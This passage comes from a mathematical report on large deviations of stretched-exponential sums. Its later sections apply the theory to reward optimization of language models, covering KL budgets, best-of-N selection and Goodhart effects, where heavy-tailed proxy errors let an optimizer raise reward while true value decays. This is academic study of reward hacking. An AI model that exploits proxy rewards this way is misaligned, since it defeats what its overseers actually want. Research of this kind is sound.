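| Every site connected to every other | 165,000 | 152,000 |
| Ring, all hops in one direction | 121,000 | 107,000 |
| Ring, three quarters of hops in one direction | 205,000 | 194,000 |

The estimate is within about 3% when every site connects to every other. On a ring the lifetimes differ by up to a third, although the equilibrium distribution is the same. The random-walk argument assumes that a particle leaving the condensate mixes with the rest of the system before it returns. When particles can hop in both directions, many return immediately, which violates this assumption.

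The same argument predicts that for large n the lifetimes grow like the exponential of the barrier height. At the crossover with α = 1/2 and σ² = 1, this exponential is about 6 for a thousand sites and about 36 million for a million sites. The simulations could not test this growth because switching becomes too rare to observe in much larger systems.

Far above the crossover, a condensate can also move without dissolving. A second cluster grows until the two are equal, and then the first drains into it. For α = 1/2 and σ² = 1, this path is, to leading order, more likely than dissolving once s exceeds about 1.77. Jansen relates the threshold s₂ to a similar change that Chleboun and Grosskinsky found in 2015 in a zero-range process whose rates depend on the system size. The threshold s₂ differs from 1.77 because it concerns the most likely state for a given maximum, not the most likely path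 between two condensed states.

These results do not prove how long a condensate takes to form from an evenly spread surplus, a question Jansen described as open in 2024. Most rigorous work on the dynamics had dealt with how an existing condensate moves, and Chleboun and Grosskinsky's lifetimes rest on a heuristic argument. Jansen's theorem gives the barrier heights that the standard methods for proving such results require.

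Beltrán, Choi and Landim (2026), in *Dimension-decaying diffusion processes as the scaling limit of condensing zero-range processes*, prove a theorem about how the condensate forms when the number of sites is fixed and the number of particles N grows. Particles leave a site holding k particles at a rate close to 1 + b/k, with b at least 1, which gives power-law weights. Over times of order N², the fractions of particles at the sites follow a diffusion. Once a site's fraction reaches zero it stays there, and sites drop out until one holds essentially all the particles. This takes a time of order N², whereas for b above 1 the finished condensate moves only over times of order N^(1+b).

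With stretched-exponential weights and a growing number of sites, the surplus near the crossover must instead pass a barrier that grows with n. There still appears to be no theorem on the formation time in this case. Proving one would require controlling how particles return to the largest site, which the random-walk estimate leaves out.

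## Unequal components, shared causes, caps and vectors

The results so far assume that the summands are independent, have the same distribution and can take arbitrarily large values. In practice, the components of a total often differ in size, respond to the same causes or have a maximum value. Comparing the probabilities of the different ways to reach a large total still works in these cases, but the most likely way may no longer be one jump in one component.

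### Different weights

Suppose the total is a weighted sum Σa_i X_i, with positive weights a_i and independent X_i from one distribution. Its variance is σ²Σa_i², so a collective deviation of size x has a negative log-probability of x²/(2σ²Σa_i²) to leading order. In the most likely division of the excess, component i contributes an amount proportional to a_i², so a component with weight 10 contributes 100 times as much as one with weight 1.

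For component i to contribute y through a jump, X_i must reach y/a_i, which has probability of about exp(−q(y/a_i)^α). This probability is highest for the component with the largest weight, a_max. The earlier formula for the crossover x* therefore applies with q/a_max^α in place of q and σ²Σa_i² in place of nσ². The jump share at the crossover stays the same because it depends only on α.

In the running example with 1,000 components, giving one component a weight of 10 raises the variance of the sum by only 10% but lowers the crossover from 1,248 to 617. Just above the new crossover, that component contributes 411, which requires its X_i to reach only 41.

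If the weights differ only slightly, the number of components can matter more than the difference in weight. With an exceptional weight of 1.1 instead of 10, the negative log-probability of a contribution of 10,000 is 95.3 nats for that component and 100 nats for any particular one of the others. Because there are 999 others, the contribution is about 9.5 times as likely to come from one of them. For a contribution of 40,000, the gap grows to 9.3 nats, and the component with the larger weight is 11 times as likely to be the source as all the others together.

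Gantert, Ramanan and Rembart (2014), in *Large Deviations for Weighted Sums of Stretched Exponential Random Variables*, prove the corresponding limit for weighted averages. They assume that the non-negative weights have a sum that converges to a non-zero limit, and that n a_max converges to a constant s. For centred summands with tail exponent α,

log P(Σa_i X_i ≥ x) ~ −q(nx/s)^α.

Only the largest weight affects this limit. The result generalizes Kiesel and Stadtmüller's theorem for light tails, in which the limit depends on the sums of all powers of the weights.

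The weights can also be random. Gantert and colleagues take independent positive variables θ_i with upper limit M and divide each by their total. The negative log-probability of a weighted average of x is then q(nx E[θ]/M)^α to leading order. If the θ_i are uniform between 0 and 1, the required jump is half as large as with equal weights, and for α = 1/2 the negative log-probability is 29% lower. The result is the same whether the sequence of weights is fixed or the probability is averaged over all sequences, because among many weights some are always close to the maximum. For light tails the two results generally differ.

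Another application is kernel smoothing, which estimates a curve by weighted local averages. The kernel's maximum height determines the large-deviation rate. For α = 1/2 and centred summands, the rate is 18% lower for a parabolic kernel that peaks at 0.75 than for a flat kernel of height 0.5. Aurzada (2019) extends the theory to infinitely many weighted summands in *Large deviations for infinite weighted sums of stretched exponential random variables*.

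### Different tails

If component i has the tail exp(−q_i x^(α_i)), then for large enough x the most likely jump is in a component with the smallest α_i, whatever the values of q_i. One such component can move the crossover.

For example, we can replace one of the 1,000 components with a symmetric variable that has α = 1/4 and the same variance of 24, which requires q = 2.53. The variance of the sum does not change, so neither does the leading term in the negative log-probability of a collective deviation. But for a jump of 1,000, that term is 14.2 nats in the new component, compared with 31.6 in any of the others. For any jump size above about 300, the new component is more likely to make the jump than the other 999 together. The crossover falls from 1,248 to 796.

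When a component has a negative weight, its lower tail affects the upper tail of the sum. Gantert and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of the weights are 1/n and the rest are −1/n. The upper tail of each X_i has exponent α, and its lower tail is exp(−t^β) with β smaller than α. The weighted sum then exceeds its mean by x with probability roughly exp(−(nx)^β), because the most likely way for this to happen is that one negatively weighted component takes a very negative value.

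For triangular arrays, Klein, Lagnoux and Petit show in *Large deviation results for triangular arrays of semiexponential random variables* how little of the tail matters:

- In the single-jump regime, the tail must have the form exp(−q y^α), to leading order in the exponent, only when y is of the order of x. From x^(1−α) up to that range, an upper bound of this form is enough.
- The variance may grow with n, as long as it is much smaller than x^(2−α)/n. This keeps the collective route more expensive than the jump.
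- In the collective regime, an upper bound exp(−q y^α) with any positive q is enough.

For an excess of 10,000 in the running example, the tail could end at a much larger value without changing the leading term of the log-probability.

### Shared causes

Now suppose the components are not independent. Let each of the 1,000 components be X_i + F/100, where F is independent of the X_i and has the same distribution. The correlation between any two components is only about 0.0001, but the total is ΣX_i + 10F. F therefore has the same effect as an extra component with weight 10, and the crossover is again at about 617.

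An excess of 2,000 can arise from a value of F near 200, with a negative log-probability of about 14 nats, compared with 76 for small shifts alone and about 43 for a jump in one of the X_i. When F jumps, each component rises by about 2, or 0.4 standard deviations. Someone who looks for unusually large components will find no more than usual and may conclude that many small deviations happened to add up, although the excess came from a jump in F.

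In this example, the median component would distinguish the two cases. F raises every component by the same amount, so the median rises by about 2. Independent small deviations with the same total raise the mean mainly by making large positive values more frequent, and hardly move the median.

Counting large components can also overstate the number of jumps. If F is added in full to 50 of the components, F = 40 raises the total by 2,000 and makes all 50 unusually large. Fifty independent jumps of 40 would have a negative log probability of 316 nats, compared with 6.3 nats for a single value of F that large.

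Components can share a cause even when their correlation is zero. In a Gaussian scale mixture, each component is RZ_i, where the Z_i are independent standard Gaussians and all components share the non-negative factor R. Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel mention uses of this model in signal processing and finance. If P(R ≥ r) = exp(−√r), each component has variance 24 and any two are uncorrelated, so the sum of 1,000 components has the same variance as in the running example.

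But the sum of the Z_i has the same distribution as √n Z for a single standard Gaussian Z, so the total divided by √n has the distribution of one component for every n. The central limit theorem does not apply, and adding components does not create a Gaussian collective regime. An excess of 2,000 has a log-probability of about −7.5 nats and most likely occurs with R near 36 and Z near 1.7. The components then have a standard deviation of about 36 instead of 4.9, and almost half of them are negative. Each component also has a heavier tail than R, because R and Z_i can both be large. The component's tail exponent is 2α/(2+α), which is 0.4 here.

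### Components with a maximum

Suppose that the components are independent again but none can exceed B. If k components reach the cap and small shifts supply the rest, the cost is

kqB^α + (x − kB)²/(2nσ²).

The estimates that follow come from minimizing this expression directly, not from a published theorem. Raising the number of capped components from k − 1 to k lowers the cost once

x > nσ²qB^(α−1) + (k − ½)B.

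So another component reaches the cap each time the excess grows by B. After the first does, the total from small shifts stays within B/2 of nσ²qB^(α−1). At that level, getting another unit of excess from small shifts lowers the log-probability by qB^(α−1) nats, which is also the average reduction per unit for a jump to the cap.

The table applies this to the running example with n = 1,000 and B = 400. Costs are in nats.

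| Excess x | Components at the cap | Supplied by small shifts | Cost with the cap | Cost without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,200 | 50 | 37.9 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,200 | 70 | 43.1 |
| 4,000 | 7 | 1,200 | 170 | 62.5 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 1,200 | 470 | 99.7 |

At an excess of 10,000, large values supply 88% of the total, but the largest component supplies only 4%. When components are capped, a small share for the largest one is therefore not evidence of a collective deviation.

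The calculation assumes that no component jumps only part of the way to the cap. This is correct if B is at most the jump size at the uncapped crossover, which is 832 here, because smaller uncapped jumps never raise the probability. With a higher cap, the first jump appears at the usual crossover and grows until it reaches B. For B = 1,600, it reaches the cap at an excess of 1,900, when small shifts supply 300. Small shifts then supply all further excess until they total 1,248, when a second component jumps by 832.

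Klein, Lagnoux and Petit prove limits for caps that grow like a power of n, and their results agree with these estimates. If the cap is much smaller than the crossover scale n^(1/(2−α)), the cost is x²/(2nσ²) up to an excess of nσ²qB^(α−1). Beyond that point it is

qB^(α−1)x − nσ²q²B^(2α−2)/2,

which is x/20 − 30 in the example. The cost is now linear in x, as it is for an exponential tail. The cap also extends the collective regime: for α = 1/2 and a cap of order n^(1/3), that regime reaches excesses of order n^(5/6) instead of n^(2/3).

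If the cap is much larger than the crossover scale and the excess x is of the same order as the cap, as many components reach the cap as fit within x, and one more makes up the remainder. For a cap of 10,000 and an excess of 25,000, two components reach 10,000 and a third reaches 5,000. To leading order, the negative log-probability is 271 nats, compared with 158 for one uncapped jump.

These formulas leave out the number of ways to choose the capped components, which matters more with many jumps than with one. There are about e^103 ways to choose 22 components out of 1,000, which lowers the negative log-probability by 103 nats. Only half of the large values are positive, so requiring all 22 to be positive adds back 15 nats. The net correction lowers the original 470 nats by 88, or nearly a fifth. The correction becomes negligible in the limit if B^α grows much faster than log n. If B stays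 fixed as n grows, the summands have finite exponential moments, and Cramér's theorem gives the correct exponential decay rate for the probability of an excess proportional to n.

### Vectors

Sometimes several totals must be large at once. An insurer might ask how likely it is that both fire claims and flood claims exceed some level in the same year. Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel found no unified definition of a stretched-exponential tail for vectors, so they proposed one. A centred random vector Y with d coordinates has such a tail if, for some α between 0 and 1 and some function J,

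x^(−α) log P(Y ≥ xt) → −J(t) as x grows.

Here t is a vector of thresholds, at least one of them positive, and Y ≥ xt means that every coordinate of Y is at least x times its threshold. Replacing negative thresholds with zero does not change J(t). J must be finite, be positive whenever some threshold is positive, and satisfy a mild continuity condition. It follows that J(λt) = λ^α J(t) for every positive λ.

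Their main theorem concerns sums of n independent vectors of this kind whose lower tails fall at least as fast as exp(−ct^α) for some positive c. If x is much larger than n^(1/(2−α)) and all thresholds are positive, then

log P(S_n ≥ xt) ~ −x^α min[J(t₁) + … + J(t_d)],

where the minimum is over all ways to write t as a sum of d vectors t₁, …, t_d with non-negative coordinates. Each non-zero t_r corresponds to one summand that makes a large jump, so at most d summands need to jump. For d = 1 this is the familiar single jump.

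The limit of d jumps comes from concavity. If the directions of any number of jumps are fixed, their total rate function is concave in their sizes, so it is lowest at a corner of the set of sizes for which the jumps add up to t. At a corner, the jumps with nonzero size have linearly independent directions, so there are at most d of them in d-dimensional space.

In one of the paper's examples, two jumps can be more likely than one to carry a sum of random vectors past a high threshold in both coordinates. Each vector is R times either (1, ε) or (ε, 1), with equal probability and independent random signs, and P(R ≥ r) = exp(−√r). With ε = 0.1, a single vector reaches 10,000 in both coordinates only if R is at least 100,000, which has probability about e^−316. Two vectors, one of each kind, can reach it together if each has an R of at least about 9,100, and the probability that both do is about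 e^−191. The paper shows that two jumps are more likely for ε below 1/4, using jumps that each reach the full threshold in one coordinate. But each vector also adds to the other coordinate, so slightly smaller jumps suffice, and two are more likely for every ε below 1/3.

In other cases one vector is enough. For a multivariate Weibull distribution, used to model components that fail from separate and common shocks, the tail is

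P(X > t) = exp(−Σλ_j t_j^α − λ₀ max t_j^α).

The last term depends only on the largest coordinate. If one vector exceeds all the thresholds, this term is counted only once, whereas separate jumps would each add a term of their own.

With light tails, the cost of a large average is a convex function of its size, while for a single stretched-exponential total it is concave. For vectors it may be neither. To show this, Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel take two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ between 0 and 1 and raise their absolute values to a power m above 2, which gives α = 2/m. Let I(t₁, t₂) be the minimum in the theorem. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.8:

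- I(1, 0) is 0.5 and I(½, 0) is 0.354. A convex function that is zero at the origin could not exceed 0.25 at the halfway point, so I is not convex.
- I(0, 1) is also 0.5, but I(0.29, 0.71) is at most 0.42. A concave function would be at least 0.5 everywhere on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so I is not concave.

The second inequality holds because the two Gaussians are correlated. When one is very large, the other is typically about 0.8 times as large, so a jump in one coordinate brings part of the excess in the other with no further loss of probability.

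Well below the crossover scale, the negative log-probability is again Gaussian and equals, to leading order, x²/n times the smallest value of ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z over all z at or above the thresholds, where Σ is the covariance matrix of one vector. The problem remains open for excesses of the order of the crossover scale. A natural guess is to minimize the sum of the Gaussian term and the terms for up to d jumps, as Brosset and colleagues do for single totals.

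Related questions arise for quantities that are not sums, such as the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix. *Spectral Large Deviations of Sparse Random Matrices* (Ganguly, Hiesmayr and Nam, 2022) studies this eigenvalue for symmetric n × n matrices with a bounded average number of non-zero entries per row. The non-zero entries have tails exp(−t^α). For α up to 1, the probability that the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 + δ times its typical size is about n^(1−(1+δ)^α), which is also roughly the probability that one entry is that large. For α between 1 and 2, several large entries can be more likely than one to produce such an eigenvalue, provided that they connect the same few rows and columns. With α = 1.8, the paper's formula implies that three linked entries become more likely than one once the eigenvalue exceeds about three times its typical size.

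## The crossover measured as an optimization budget

In the earlier sections, large totals arose by chance. Optimization produces them deliberately. Suppose that a system draws its outputs from a fixed distribution, called the base policy, and that every output receives a reward score. Optimizing the reward means replacing the base policy P with a new policy Q under which high scores are more common. The usual measure of how far Q has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

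KL(Q‖P) = the average, under Q, of log(Q(y)/P(y)).

The KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero only if the two policies are the same. A limit D on this divergence is a KL budget.

In practice the reward is a proxy U for some true value V, and the error is U − V. For now we take V to be the same for every output, so a higher U always means a higher error.

### The price of a guarantee

Let A be the event that the error is at least x. Conditioning the base policy on A removes every output outside A and multiplies the probability of every other output by 1/P(A). The log-ratio in the definition is then −log P(A) for each remaining output, and so is its average:

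KL(P(·|A)‖P) = −log P(A).

No other policy guarantees A for less. If R puts all its probability on A, then R(y)/P(y) is R(y)/P(y|A) times 1/P(A). Taking logarithms and averaging under R gives

KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖P(·|A)) − log P(A),

and the first term on the right is never negative. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) treats the general problem of finding the distribution closest to P in a given set, which probabilists call the I-projection of P.

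The negative log probability of a large sum is therefore also the smallest KL budget that guarantees an error of that size. In the running example with 1,000 summands, an optimizer needs about 20.8 nats, to leading order, to guarantee an excess of 1,000.

A policy that reaches A only with probability p needs less. Its divergence is at least

p log(p/P(A)) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−P(A))),

which for a rare event is about p times −log P(A), minus at most 0.69 nats. If a guarantee costs 100 nats, reaching A half the time costs only 49.3.

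### Best-of-N selection

A simple way to optimize a reward is best-of-N selection, which draws N independent outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. For rewards with a continuous distribution,

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

To see why, let u be the probability that a fresh output from the base policy has a lower reward than a given output. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of N outputs it has density N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log N + (N−1) log u under this density, and the average of log u is −1/N.

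*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the formula when the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and no two outputs share a reward. Many earlier papers had used it without such conditions. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound when there are finitely many possible outputs. For two equally likely outputs with different rewards, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large N is. But if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2N(N−1)δ. It is therefore accurate for long texts, each of which is very improbable, unless N is enormous.

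For large N, the divergence D is close to log N − 1, so best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats and best-of-1,000,000 uses 12.8. The surprisal of the winning reward level averages about D + 1.6 nats, compared with D + 1 for conditioning with the same budget. The two methods therefore reach similar reward levels, although best-of-N does not guarantee any particular level.

### How much optimization reaches the crossover

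When the error is a sum of n independent components with stretched-exponential tails, the probability estimates that Brosset and colleagues derived for many small deviations and for one large jump convert directly into optimization budgets. The conversion and the numbers based on it are calculations made for this report, not published results about reward models.

The crossover budget is the number of nats needed to reach x*, the deviation at which a single jump becomes more likely than many small deviations. Since x* grows like n^(1/(2−α)), the budget x*²/(2nσ²) grows like n^(α/(2−α)). With ten times as many components, the budget is 1.39 times as large when α = 1/4, 2.2 times as large when α = 1/2, and 6.6 times as large when α = 0.9. In the running example, it is 1.125(24n)^(1/3) nats.

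| Components | Crossover budget (nats) | N for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.1 | 9 × 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 32.5 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 324.5 | 2 × 10¹⁴¹ |

These are leading-order estimates, and for 1,000 components the corrections amount to several nats, which can change N by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Even so, ordinary best-of-N selection would stay well inside the collective regime if the error had 1,000 independent components of this kind. With 100 components, the crossover is much closer to what repeated sampling can reach.

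Solving the cost formulas for x gives the error level that D nats can guarantee:

- √(2nσ²D) below the crossover budget
- about (D/q)^(1/α) far above it

The table shows both ranges for the running example with n = 1,000.

| Budget D (nats) | Error level | Share of the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 693 | near 0 |
| 20 | 980 | near 0 |
| 32.5 | 1,248 | changes from near 0 to 0.67 |
| 50 | 2,620 | 0.91 |
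| 100 | 10,060 | 0.99 |

Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 nats raises the error level by 41%, while doubling it from 50 to 100 nats nearly quadruples the error level. The curve is concave below the crossover and convex well above it. It has a corner at the crossover, where the increase in error level per additional nat jumps from 19 to 58.

One could look for this change of curvature in plots of reward against KL divergence. Mroueh notes that in several experiments the reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL. A sum of stretched-exponential components produces the same curve below its crossover budget, so a square-root curve up to some D does not rule out a convex part at larger budgets. Finding a convex part would not be conclusive either, because a single heavy-tailed component, or a cause shared by many components, could also produce one.

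### Raising the average instead

Most training methods raise the average reward rather than require every output to reach a threshold. For heavy tails these targets are very different, because an optimizer can raise the average by giving a tiny probability to enormous errors while leaving almost all outputs as they were.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers fit a reward model to human judgements and train a language model to score highly on it, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

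Their Theorem 1 covers every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any M and any positive ε, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

The proof starts from a variable X with mean zero and chooses a large level t. It scales up the part of the distribution above t until that part has probability c/t, and scales down the rest to compensate. Two things then happen as t grows:

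- The values above t contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean. The rest contributes almost nothing, so the new mean is at least c in the limit.
- The divergence is at most about (c/t) · (−log P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence tends to zero.

For a stretched-exponential tail, the divergence is about c q t^(α−1), minus a smaller term of order (log t)/t, so how fast it vanishes depends strongly on α. The next table gives the number of nats, calculated from Kwa and colleagues' construction, needed to raise the mean by about 1 when P(X ≥ x) = exp(−x^α).

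| Size of the rare errors | Their probability | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.009 | 0.40 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.10 |

At α = 0.9, the required optimization budget falls to 0.1 nats only when errors reach size 10¹⁰. The theorem holds for both values of α, but if real errors cannot come close to that size, it matters little in practice when α is close to 1.

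Small shifts can also take fewer nats than rare jumps. With 1,000 components in the running example, raising the mean error by 1 through small shifts takes 1/48,000 of a nat, less than any entry in the table except the last one for α = 0.5. But the number of nats needed grows with the square of the target for small shifts, and only in proportion to the target for rare jumps. Raising the mean error by 1,000 takes 20.8 nats with small shifts, but only about 1 nat with a jump of a million in one output out of a thousand.

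The mean can grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. If the probability of an error near t is t^(−r), with r between α and 1, the mean is about t^(1−r) and the divergence is about q t^(α−r). For α = 1/2, r = 3/4 and q = 1, errors of size 10⁸ give a mean of 100 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, while errors of size 10¹² give a mean of 1,000 and a divergence of 0.001 nats.

### Light tails prevent this

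Kwa and colleagues prove the converse in Theorem 2. If the original distribution is light-tailed, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the new mean, which approaches the old one as the divergence tends to zero.

A standard inequality shows where the tail comes in. For every s > 0, a policy with divergence D from the base policy has a mean error of at most

(D + log E[e^(sX)])/s,

where E is the average under the base policy. For a centred Gaussian the best choice of s gives √(2σ²D). Mroueh proves the same ceiling for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose generating function is no larger than that of a Gaussian. For sub-gamma rewards, which allow tails as heavy as an exponential, the ceiling has an additional term proportional to D. For a heavy tail the inequality gives no bound at all, for the same reason that Cramér's method fails.

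Theorem 3 extends the first result from distributions of numbers to policies that generate text one token at a time. It assumes that each token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the rewards of the base policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

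The proof multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the old and new distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of rewards. The next-token probabilities of the new distribution then define the required policy. None of the three theorems assumes that the error is independent of the true value.

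The result depends on which divergence is used. The KL divergence averages the log-ratio under the new policy, so an enormous ratio matters little if the policy rarely produces those outputs. The Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio. In the table's first example with α = 0.5, errors of size 10⁴ have a base probability of e^(−100) and a new probability of 10⁻⁴. The KL divergence is 0.009 nats, but the Rényi divergence is about 82. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a fixed Rényi budget prevents unbounded growth of the reward for a class of tails that includes stretched exponentials. Both divergences equal −log P(A) when conditioning on a threshold, because the ratio is the same for every output that remains.

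### A KL penalty

Instead of fixing a budget, a training method can charge for divergence. It then looks for the policy Q that maximizes

E_Q[U] − β KL(Q‖P),

where β is the price of one nat in units of reward. Beirami and colleagues give the well-known solution: the best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(U/β) and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same exponential tilt that produced many small deviations, with s = 1/β. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gain in average reward is then determined by the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Taking the logarithm of the tilt gives the constant: the gain is β times that sum.

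The solution exists only if the average of exp(U/β) is finite. For a heavy upper tail, this average is infinite for every β, so the penalized problem has no best policy. By Theorem 1, rare jumps can raise the mean by any amount with almost no divergence, so the objective is unbounded however large β is.

If each component is capped at B, with larger values counted as B, an optimum exists again. Because the error is a sum, exp(U/β) is a product with one factor for each component. The optimal policy therefore tilts each component separately, and the components remain independent. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding statement for texts whose tokens are independent and whose reward is a sum over tokens.

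In each component, the tilt changes the weight of a large value y from exp(−q y^α) to

exp(y/β − q y^α).

The exponent is a convex function of y, so it is largest at one of the two ends, either near zero or at the cap. The cap has the larger weight once B/β exceeds qB^α, which means that β is below

B^(1−α)/q.

All components have the same tail and the same β, so they pass this point together. The next table, also calculated directly, gives the expected number of components near the cap for the running example with n = 1,000 and B = 10,000, where the critical value of β is 100.

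| β | Components near the cap |
|---|---|
| 110 | 0.1 |
| 105 | 9 |
| 102 | 130 |
| 100 | 500 |
| 95 | 995 |

Lowering β by 14% raises the number of saturated components at the optimum from almost none to almost a thousand. There is almost no range of β in which a single component accounts for the error. Around β = 107, the expected number of components near the cap is about one, but the components are independent, so the actual number is often zero or two.

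### One jump belongs to threshold selection

The same budget can thus produce quite different errors, depending on the objective. With 50 nats, 1,000 components and a cap of 10,000, conditioning on a threshold guarantees an error of about 3,300, almost all of it from one component. (The earlier value of 2,620 for 50 nats leaves out the choice among the components.) The policy with the highest mean error for this budget corresponds to β = 108, and its mean error is about 5,600. In 58% of its outputs, no component is near the cap and the error averages a little over 200. In the other 42%, one or more components are near 10,000.

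Jumping to the cap every time would require more than 90 nats, even after allowing for the choice of component. The mean-maximizing policy therefore jumps to the cap only some of the time, while threshold selection makes a smaller jump every time.

This difference disappears when the cap stays fixed and the budget grows in proportion to the number of components. Yang and colleagues prove that for independent tokens and a bounded additive reward, best-of-N with N = e^D then becomes equivalent to maximizing the mean reward with a budget of D, in the sense that the divergence between the two policies, divided by text length, tends to zero. Both methods shift or saturate many components, and random variation in how many are saturated becomes relatively unimportant.

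Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the equivalence to texts in which each token depends on a limited number of preceding ones, provided that the reward is a sum of local terms. They also find that, for an output of length one, the two policies agree exactly only if the reward has a maximum and the distance below it is exponentially distributed. A reward with a stretched-exponential upper tail has no maximum, so it cannot meet this condition.

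One large jump therefore results from selecting by a threshold, with a budget above the crossover but too small to push a component to its cap. Best-of-N approximates this kind of selection. Maximizing the mean instead produces rare jumps that are as large as possible, and a weak enough penalty saturates nearly every component.

All these calculations describe optimal policies, which training may not find. Kwa and colleagues stress that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on training dynamics. With a penalty, they think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow large than the divergence is to vanish. Learning from sampled outputs also requires some of those outputs to contain the jump. A jump with a base probability of e^(−100) will not appear in any realistic number of samples unless earlier training has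 made it more likely. A local search that gradually enlarges one component also may not cross the barrier between the collective state and the jump state.

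## How much true value survives when the error can jump

So far the true value V has been the same for every output. Now suppose V varies, so a high proxy score U = V + X can come from a high V, a large error X, or some of both. If an optimizer accepts only outputs with U ≥ t, their average true value is E[V | U ≥ t].

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about this average when V and X are independent:

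- **Theorem 5.** Suppose that X is subexponential, that V has a finite mean, and that t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p above 1. Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows.
- **Theorem 6.** Suppose that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, and that V has a finite mean and no upper bound. Then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

In the first case, the outputs with the most extreme scores are on average no better than outputs from the base policy. Smooth tails of the form exp(−q x^α) with α below 1 belong to this case, as do power laws. The sum of a fixed number of such components does too, because it is also subexponential. For α above 1, the ratio in Theorem 6 is about exp(−qαt^(α−1)), which tends to 0, so the average true value has no upper bound.

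At α = 1 that ratio stays at e^(−q), and neither theorem applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out this case for an exponential error and a true value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. As the threshold rises, the average true value increases at first and then stays constant. By their formula, that constant is 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and 0.58 if it is 1.

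The condition with t^p in Theorem 5 concerns outputs whose true value is very large. If P(V > t) falls like t^(−a) and P(X > t) like t^(−b), such outputs contribute about t^(1+b−a) to the average, which vanishes only if a > b + 1. A Gaussian V always meets the condition when the error is stretched-exponential.

### Four regions

The proof of Theorem 5 starts from the fact that an output with true value v passes the threshold with probability P(X ≥ t − v). It then chooses a distance h that grows with t, but so slowly that the tail of X hardly changes between t − h and t + h. This divides the possible values of V into four regions:

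- V below −h. Such values are rare, and they also require an error above t + h.
- V between −h and h. The tail of X is nearly flat here, so all these values pass the threshold with nearly the same probability, and the distribution of V keeps its shape.
- V between h and t − h. Both V and X must be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large error.
- V above t − h. The lighter tail of V makes this much less likely than an error of that size.

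Only the second region matters in the limit, and it returns the original mean.

The same region also determines how fast the mean returns. An output with true value v passes with a probability roughly proportional to e^(v/ℓ), where ℓ = t^(1−α)/(qα) is the distance defined in the discussion of insensitivity. For a Gaussian V with variance s², this weighting raises the mean by s²/ℓ, or s²qαt^(α−1). With a single error variable, the expression holds for any α below 2. As t grows, the gain decays if α is below 1, stays constant if α = 1 and grows if α is above 1.

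Theorem 6 has a shorter proof. For any level c, outputs with V above c + 1 need at least one unit less error to pass than outputs with V below c. As t grows, that unit makes them more likely to pass by a factor that grows without limit, so the average true value eventually exceeds c.

### Rise, drop and decay

Theorem 5 gives only the end point, and V can first rise a long way when the error has many components. To see the whole path, let V be Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², independent of an error with n components, each with variance σ², and let Σ² = s² + nσ². The results in this part are leading-order calculations that have not been checked in any published paper.

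V simply joins the ordinary summands, so the cost of a proxy gain u with a jump of size y is the same as before, with Σ² in place of nσ². Of whatever the small shifts supply, V receives the share s²/Σ². The earlier results for sums then give three stages:

- Below the crossover there is no jump, and the gain in V is s²u/Σ².
- At the crossover the contribution of small shifts falls from u to αu/(2−α), as in the rate function of Brosset and colleagues. The gain in V therefore falls to α/(2−α) of its previous value.
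- Above the crossover, the balance condition makes the gain s²qαy^(α−1), which approaches s²qαu^(α−1) as the jump takes over.

Take α = 1/2, q = 1, Σ² = 1,000 and s² = 500, so that V and the error contribute equally to the proxy's variance. The crossover is at u = 150, where the leading-order negative log-probability is 11.25 nats.

| Proxy gain u | Cost (nats) | Largest error component | Gain in V | V's share of the proxy gain |
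|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.8 | near 0 | 30 | 50% |
| just below 150 | 11.25 | near 0 | 75 | 50% |
| just above 150 | 11.25 | 100 | 25 | 17% |
| 300 | 16.9 | 270 | 15 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 31.5 | 984 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,995 | 2.5 | 0.03% |

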